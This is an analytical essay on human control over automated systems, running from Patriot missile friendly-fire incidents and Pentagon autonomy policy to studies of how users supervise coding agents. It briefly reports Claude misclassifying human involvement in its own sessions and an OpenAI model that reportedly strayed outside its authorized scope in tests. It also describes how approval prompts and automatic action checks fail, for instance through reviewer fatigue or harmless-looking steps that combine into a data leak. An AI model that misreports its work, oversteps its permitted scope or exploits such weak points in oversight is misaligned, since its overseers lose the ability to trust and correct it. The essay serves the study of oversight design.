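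A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The screen showed the apparent missile coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 5,500 metres, just as the pilot began to descend, and killed both airmen.

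The inquiry found several contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. A reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF would have prevented the shot, but the IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could also have queried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

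The crew knew little about the surrounding airspace because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry lists this "autonomous" operation as another contributory factor, meaning that the crew was working apart from its headquarters rather than that the machine was operating by itself.

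The crew had about a minute to decide, six times as long as in the invented example. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had hardly any independent information with which to question the symbol on the screen.

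The summary describes the crew as launching the missile but does not mention the battery's mode. The mode may have made little difference, because a crew that believed the classification would have approved the shot in one mode and not vetoed it in the other.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

In another incident, the pilot of an American F-16 fighter attacked a Patriot radar. Fox News reported that the radar had mistakenly tracked the aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq, and its public summary attributes the attack to a belief that the battery was an enemy missile system. The summary does not cover how the battery had classified the F-16 or what its crew did, and the full report is secret. The incident makes it harder to assume that a person's decision to fire is safer than a machine's, because the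 pilot made this decision and was wrong.

The loss of the US Navy F/A-18 was the strangest of the three because commanders had already ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby after the Tornado incident. The computer could then stay in automatic mode without firing, giving people a second look at each target.

Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. A Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. On its final approach, the interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar, found the F/A-18 instead, and killed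 the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor. Hawley considers this hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that they knew at the time what they had hit. Nobody seems to have decided to shoot. The officer gave an order to get ready, and once the system was ready, the computer fired without a separate order.

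### One bad shot in 20,500 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot fired on eleven targets, the nine missiles and two coalition aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were against its own side, even though it mistakenly fired on only about one in every 20,500 coalition flights.

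Both figures are correct. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare error produces a large share of the alarms. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles and Patriot had still made two mistakes, those mistakes would have been about 0.2% of the alarms. The board observed that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war. The campaign was outside Patriot's functioning envelope, in the sense used earlier for simpler machines.

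### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias is a tendency to give a computer's output more weight than the evidence justifies. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a danger because no alarm sounded. Hawley uses a related term, "automation misuse", for unwarranted reliance on a system, and identifies it as a major contributor to the 2003 shootings.

"Bias" suggests that the operators were careless, which seems unfair. The Army was as responsible for the bias as they were, because it trained them to trust the software. In a real attack, a crew that checked too long could have died.

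More careful operators might not have been enough. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* describes other problems besides lack of practice. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, she argued, and then rely on people to watch the machine. Even a motivated person can't stay effectively attentive for much more than half an hour when hardly anything happens. An operator who has to take over must also work out quickly what is happening.

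She also argues that if designers have a computer make decisions because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, then a person can't check in real time that it has decided correctly. The operator can only judge whether the answer looks plausible, and in wartime it is plausible that an anti-radiation missile is heading for a Patriot radar.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Hawley reports that after 1991 the Army instead cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

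### Does a veto keep the decision human?

A person could have stopped either shot, but that seems too weak a reason to say that the machine fired only because people let it. The same argument would apply to a veto that lasted a tenth of a second, which is too short for anyone to use.

A veto helps only if the person has time to use it, knows what will happen without it, and has some basis for disagreeing with the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time but little basis for disagreeing. The officer in the F/A-18 incident did not realise that his order would lead to a shot. A household robot gains nothing by asking someone who is as likely to be wrong as it is. Similarly, a crew that knows only what the computer has inferred will tend to repeat the computer's mistakes, however long the crew thinks.

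Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. This seems right about the moment of firing, but people had shaped the decision earlier. Someone chose criteria broad enough to include a descending Tornado, and others wrote the rules of engagement, sent the battery out without its communications equipment, and set the switch to automatic. Like the designers of the airport train, they did much of the deciding in advance, but they had far less control over what the system would encounter. If the human judgement lies in those earlier choices, it makes little sense to hold only the last person at the console responsible.

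### What slower firing would cost

Never firing would prevent friendly fire but leave defended areas exposed to missiles, and the argument for machine speed rests on that danger. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Some might have landed if every shot had required a call to headquarters first.

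Hawley accepts this argument despite his criticisms. In a saturation attack, where many missiles arrive at once, people who had to approve every shot would fall behind. He warns of crews that trust the machine too little as well as too much.

The most drastic response to the shootings shows the danger of restricting Patriot too much. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get that permission. In Hawley's view, the order took Patriot out of the war, and the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles at it.

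Machine speed is valuable against ballistic missiles, especially in large numbers. It was much harder to justify against a single track in a sky full of friendly aircraft, when the crew could have waited a little. The same battery may face both situations on the same day, so a single switch for everything is a crude control. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points where a crew can influence an engagement without taking it over.

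### The remedies

The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003, and taught crews to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. But in 2017 he found that training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made the same sort of mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

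Better identification would help more directly, since it gives the crew evidence that does not depend on how an object flies. The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly" and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed a problem that exercises had revealed before the war. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air defence systems. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. With such a warning, the Tornado's crew would have known to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

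Changes to the firing rules have had mixed results. The standby order added a second check, but also led to a misunderstanding that killed a pilot. When Hawley wrote, the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots, which protects aircraft but slows firing. The Defense Science Board wanted software and displays that would give operators more control over major actions, which would address Hawley's complaint more directly than another layer of permission.

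| Question | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it, and when? | The crew, throughout | The crew, throughout, though with little to do until a track appears |
| What variation does it cope with? | Ambiguous tracks, if the crew has the time and information to judge them | Many fast missiles; ambiguous tracks much less well |
| Who deliberates? | The computer, about classification; the crew, about whether to fire | The computer, by criteria that people set earlier; the crew, if it has time |
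| Which decisions stay with people? | The criteria, the rules of engagement and each shot | The criteria, the rules, the choice of mode, and a veto |

### Directive 3000.09

The US defence department first issued its main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires realistic testing and suitable training. It doesn't cover mines, unguided munitions or weapons that an operator steers by hand. It prohibits no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when it came out.

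Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains the directive's categories. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons fall between the two, because they act alone but allow a person to step in. By these definitions, Patriot seems to be semi-autonomous in one mode and operator-supervised in the other.

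What a weapon is allowed to do matters as well as what it can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out an entire attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive says an operator must approve each strike.

The directive has no agreed definition of "appropriate". American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. They have a fair argument in Patriot's case, since a crew under a saturation attack can't deliberate as it could over one doubtful track. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clearing up its ambiguities, and Patriot's history supports that complaint too. Hawley writes that for about 20 years air defence systems had to remain under "positive human control",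 another phrase that nobody clearly defined. The requirement had little effect on design or operations, because officials could claim to meet it by having "a warm body" at the controls.

### Anthropic and the defence department

In February 2026 the department and Anthropic fell out over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other things. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule this out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, but that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them and adequate safeguards did not yet exist. The department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said it had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

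Both sides said they didn't want Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon at that point, but they disagreed about who should set the limit. The department's position has some merit, because a government answers to voters and courts for its use of weapons, and a supplier's restrictions could be awkward during a war. The advantage of Anthropic's position is that the department can change a directive on its own, but not a contract.

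Patriot's record somewhat supports the concern about reliability, since a system can be right about nearly every flight and still kill people on its own side. It is only indirect evidence about language models, which work very differently. Human involvement may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because crews were involved in the decisions that led to the friendly-fire deaths of 2003.

The policy has been under revision since then. In a June memorandum, the president told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum gave the department 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, according to Just Security, but no new version appears to have come out by early December.

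The department had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine as foreseeing a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode is much the same step, but the doctrine applies to targeting in general. It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That can be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about the future.

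*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department is building an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it ready for initial operations by October 2027. The department's guidelines for responsible AI call for real-time monitoring, but they are not binding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The survey covered only ten officials, working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, some at an early stage. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

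## Coding agents: one model, several degrees of autonomy

A Patriot crew has a single switch between semi-automatic and automatic mode. Users of a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs software, have many such settings and can change them partway through a job. The model stays the same, so coding agents are useful for studying the effect of permission alone.

### A model that calls tools in a loop

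Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* adopts a common short definition of an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to find out why her website charges some customers twice.

1. An ordinary program around the model, often called a harness, sends the model her request and a list of tools, such as reading a file, changing a file and running a command.
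2. The model replies with a tool call, which might be the name of a file to read.
3. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.
4. The model produces another call. It might change a line of code, run the website's tests, discover that one still fails, and try something else.
5. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, either to report that it has finished or to ask a question.

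The model only produces text and the harness does everything else, so a permission check can go between steps 2 and 3. The harness can carry out a call immediately, hold it until a person approves, or refuse it, without changing what the model is able to do.

The meaning of "agent" is not fully settled. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for somebody, while Anthropic's definition describes language models directing their own steps and use of tools. A program that waits for approval before every command fits the second definition better than the first. The paper also cites a study in which users were unsure of their own role and sometimes misunderstood when they had to take over.

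### One request, five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without the user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. To illustrate this, they describe how an agent would handle the same request with the user in each of five roles, while the model, tools and computer stay the same. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

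1. **Operator.** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user asks, and offers to complete lines of code while the user analyses data.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the work, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. They work side by side on a shared document, and the user can take over any part.
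3. **Consultant.** The agent does the work but asks for the user's opinion on the plan, the topics to pursue and the reliability of its sources. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent shows its plan without inviting comments and chooses the datasets itself. It turns to the user only when it is stuck, for instance at a login screen, or when it needs confirmation of something important.
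5. **Observer.** The agent turns the request into a finished report by itself. The user can read a log of its activity and can shut it down, but cannot correct its course.

The difference between a user who acts as a consultant and one who acts as an approver is easiest to see near the end of the job. The agent might ask a consultant what the report should be like. It would ask an approver to confirm that the report should be a short document in bullet points, and offer alternatives only if the approver refused. Both users have a say, but the approver is responding to a choice the agent has already made. Engineers had much the same role as the approver when Claude drafted waypoints for the Mars rover.

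The observer is on the loop only in a crude sense, because they have to stop the whole job to stop one step. A Patriot operator, by contrast, can abort one interceptor and leave the battery running.

These levels describe the user's part well, but they leave out what the agent can affect, which Feng and colleagues treat separately as "agency". An agent that can only use a calculator could run all day without supervision and have a lot of autonomy but little agency. The levels also describe only one user with one agent. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes setups in which software assigns work from a backlog to several agents and a person steps in only when something fails. Even if each agent is at the approver level, a person overseeing twenty of them might have the same trouble as the taxi helpers when many requests arrive at once.

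An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to describe. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, the evaluators add approvals, then advice, and so on until it reaches the threshold. The help it needed determines its level. But a low rating could mean either that the developer designed the agent to ask for help or that it isn't good enough to succeed alone. The test therefore mixes autonomy with capability, which the levels are supposed to separate.

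### Separate ratings for capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by giving every system two ratings. The researchers wrote the scheme for reviews at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. A condensed version follows.

| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Allowed autonomy: what it may do |
|---|---|---|
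| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result | Perform one limited task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason about a question and give advice | Recommend, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a task that a person has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action, or another safeguard |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
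| 5 | Run and adapt a whole operation | Run an operation under policies that people set beforehand |

The capability rating sets an upper limit on the allowed autonomy, and the reviewers lower the autonomy level from there until the risk is acceptable. One of the company's systems finds gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and starts jobs to fill them. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability at level 4 but allow it only level 3 autonomy, because a bad repair job could corrupt other data downstream. They could also run it at level 2, where it would recommend repairs and people would carry them out.

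A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 reports a year from oil and gas wells. Its capability is at level 3, and the company restricts it to advice. A wrong choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down the well, and there is often no independent way to check the system's conclusions. Whether people can reverse an action is central to the scheme. Zheng and colleagues consider a coding agent's changes reversible if a system keeps every earlier version, but they consider an agent's commands to a chemical plant irreversible.

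The upper limit is the least convincing part. The table would keep an airport train at the lowest level of permission, although the train runs safely without anyone approving its movements. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly restricted scope, which is hard to reconcile with their table. The limit makes more sense for open-ended work, where nobody has prepared the surroundings. The two examples also come from the company that designed the scheme, and the paper doesn't report whether the chosen levels prevented any harm.

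### What people let Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures on how much autonomy people allow in practice. It covers millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the API, which customers use to connect their own programs to Claude. Researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could examine only single actions in the API data.

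Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

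The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks. That is plausible, but people may take weeks to give a new model longer jobs, which would smooth out any jump caused by the model itself.

People's habits also differed with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Both trends would be consistent with people gradually moving from being in the loop, where they approve actions in advance, to being on the loop, where they step in when something goes wrong.

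This doesn't establish that the experienced users supervised well. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that users were paying attention, but they are poor evidence that those users would notice a dangerous command. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people changing a cautious default setting to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the tool from the start, so they may differ from those who stopped using it.

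People appeared to have some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks in customers' own programs, but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the work that is hardest to check receives less supervision.

The turn lengths are direct measurements, but Claude estimated how complex a task was, how risky an action was and whether a person was involved. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying records, and in the checks they could make, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic was also studying its own product with data from one company, and nearly half the actions in its wider sample were software engineering. Code is unusually easy to test, so people may be slower to stop requiring approvals in law or medicine.

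A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It divides decisions into planning (what to do and when it is done) and execution (how to do it). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Each instruction led to about ten actions. Claude again did the classifying. The study leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity, so the true amount of unsupervised work is probably higher.

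### Five hours of work in fifteen minutes

People often quote a much larger number when they discuss how long agents can work alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They run the model on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

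P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 5 hours and b is 1, the model has an 83% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a twenty-hour task.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, at a time when the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, while turn length is how long the model itself works. The model might finish a five-hour task in fifteen minutes. A faster version of the same model would have shorter turns but the same horizon in METR's estimate.

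METR's tests also have no users who can interrupt the model and no real consequences. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable, but still concludes, partly on this evidence, that models could handle more freedom than people give them. The comparison gives that conclusion little support, because a model fails half the tasks at its horizon, and whether it should work alone depends on how much harm its failures would do.

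Time horizons have since grown. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the tests can no longer show much about the limits of the strongest models. They also don't measure how long people would let a model run.

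### Two hundred approvals or ten

Suppose a coding agent takes 200 actions to fix the shop's billing error, and ten of them would be hard or impossible to undo, such as sending refunds. If the owner spends 10 seconds on each action, she needs

200 × 10 seconds = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

If she reviews only the ten irreversible actions, at a minute each, she needs 10 minutes and gives each one six times as much attention. Spending a minute on each of the 200 would take more than three hours. Reviewing only irreversible actions is another form of the household robot's rule for asking. Ten irreversible actions may be a high estimate, since Anthropic reports that only 0.8% of actions in its wider sample appeared to be irreversible, or fewer than two in 200.

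Requiring approval for every action puts each one in front of a person, but that person may stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the study replaced the text of a request with a plainly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

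Anthropic ran the test itself, and the results helped justify a change the company wanted to make. The testers were working on a practice project, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own work. Still, the decline during a session is what one would expect from research on automation bias, and the shop owner's 200 requests would take her well past the fiftieth request.

Selective approval depends on something else, the filter that picks out the ten actions. Say that a careful one-minute review catches 80% of the dangerous actions it covers, while quick reviews of everything catch 13.6%. If the filter flags a fraction f of the dangerous actions, selective approval catches 0.8f of them, and it does better than approving everything when

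0.8f > 0.136, or f > 0.17.

So even a fairly poor filter could do better than a tired reviewer. But the 80% is invented, and the calculation treats each action as harmful or harmless on its own. An agent might copy the customer list into a new file, which is easy to undo, and later publish the folder containing that file, an action somebody may have marked as routine. Neither step might look alarming, but together they expose customers' details. An owner who reviewed only the ten flagged actions might see neither step, while one who reviewed all 200 would see both, but perhaps twenty minutes apart and for ten seconds each. Selective approval can also let through a reversible mistake that nobody notices in time to undo.

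People could instead review the plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that they engage more with plans, although it may only mean that people have more opinions about what to build than about which command to run. A good plan can still be carried out badly, so reviewing plans works best when people also approve the few actions that can't be undone.

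Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode. A separate program checks each action, allows it if it seems safe, and blocks it if it seems destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own files and systems. Claude can then try a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on.

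The same model therefore gives different answers to the four questions, depending on a setting.

| Question | Claude Code with approval for every change or command | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it, and when? | The user, before each change or command | An automatic check, before each action; the user, when something is blocked or looks wrong |
| What variation does it cope with? | Unfamiliar code and failed tests, while the user is there to answer | The same, including for hours when the user is away |
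| Who deliberates? | The model, about how to do the work; the user, about the plan and each request | The model, about how to do the work; the user, mostly about the plan |
| Which decisions stay with people? | The goal, most of the plan and each permission | The goal, most of the plan, the choice of mode and some doubtful cases |

Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anybody safer. It thinks the priority should be that people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the evidence on approvals supports its objection to requiring them for every action. The claim about monitoring needs more evidence, because these studies have not shown that people who monitor an agent catch dangerous actions more reliably than people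 who approve each action.

### Do capability and autonomy rise together?

Capability and autonomy are often linked in practice. People don't leave a poor programmer unsupervised on important systems, and a model that gets stuck after two steps can't work alone for long, whatever its settings. People also supervise models less as they improve. In a conversation on Simon Willison's blog, one of the people behind Claude Code recalls that users of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, were still reading permission requests. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

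Intelligence and autonomy are connected, particularly in difficult work where mistakes have serious consequences. For a given task and acceptable error rate, a more capable system usually needs less help, as the kitchen robot did when it used the better of its two language models.

But competence only gives people a reason to allow more autonomy, and somebody still has to allow it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that users could not start a large task and walk away, because by default they had to approve every file change and command. A better model would still have had to wait for that approval. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer credits auto mode for an agent that worked from ten at night until five in the morning. This is marketing, but auto mode clearly makes such a run possible, because an agent that needs approval for every change and command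 can't keep working while the user is asleep.

How much an agent does alone also depends partly on the user's skill at the task. In the later study, each instruction from people Claude rated as novices led to about five actions, compared with about twelve for experts. The gap appeared in every kind of work, and a smaller one remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the type of task and the model family. An expert can give an instruction precise enough to keep the agent working for longer.

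Greater capability can be a reason to permit less autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions, which are autonomy, the complexity of their goals, the range of tasks they can do, and efficacy, meaning how much they can change their surroundings. An agent with access to a bank account has more efficacy than the same model with access to a folder of notes, so a sensible owner might supervise it more closely.

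### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, argue that developers should not build agents with the highest level of autonomy. They reviewed products, surveys, news reports and earlier research, and considered how greater autonomy would affect fourteen values, including safety, privacy and accuracy.

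Mitchell and colleagues begin by observing that the models behind agents make mistakes. A person can ignore a wrong answer from a model that only answers questions, but when a model chooses its own next step, one mistake can lead to others. Steps that seem safe separately can also combine into something harmful. An agent that can write and run any code may do things that the limits people set in advance don't cover. Trust makes this worse, because people are more likely to believe a system's errors if it is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks grow as people give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to offset them. They prefer agents that leave people some control.

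They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports human control when people can check the computer against other information, as they could in 1980. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado mostly lacked such information.

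Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and executing new code. By the table's standard, Claude Code would be fully autonomous even when it waits for approval of every command. The table ranks agents by what they can do, but their argument is about control that people have given up. That argument is stronger if it applies only to agents that nobody can restrict or stop.

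Mitchell and colleagues also argue from reasoning and examples, without measuring harm at each level. Anthropic's ratings show why the task matters as well as the level. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave automatic meeting reminders an average of 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while fetching patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A rule based on autonomy alone would restrict the reminders first, even though they were rated less risky. The ratings are still consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' claim that a given system becomes riskier when people have less control over it, since an agent that fetched medical records without any supervision could well be worse.

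Defenders of full autonomy have offered several replies, some of which Mitchell and colleagues discuss. One is that strong AI could make up for human error and irrationality. Another is that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, would be fully autonomous and could help to solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. That seems right, at least for these problems, since a system could help with either and still have an off switch.

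Feng and colleagues reply more practically that their observer level, which does keep an off switch, may be justified when a person's involvement would make the result worse, for instance because the material is too complex for the person to follow. It may also be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where mistakes can't affect anything outside. The first condition is harder to accept, because a person who can't follow the work also can't easily tell whether the agent did it well. The second is more persuasive if the environment really is closed.

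Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are reliably aligned with what people want, and those capabilities are significantly limited. An agent that sorts test data on an isolated computer might qualify. The agents that companies most want to run unsupervised work for hours on live systems with internet access, and would fail at least the first condition. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.
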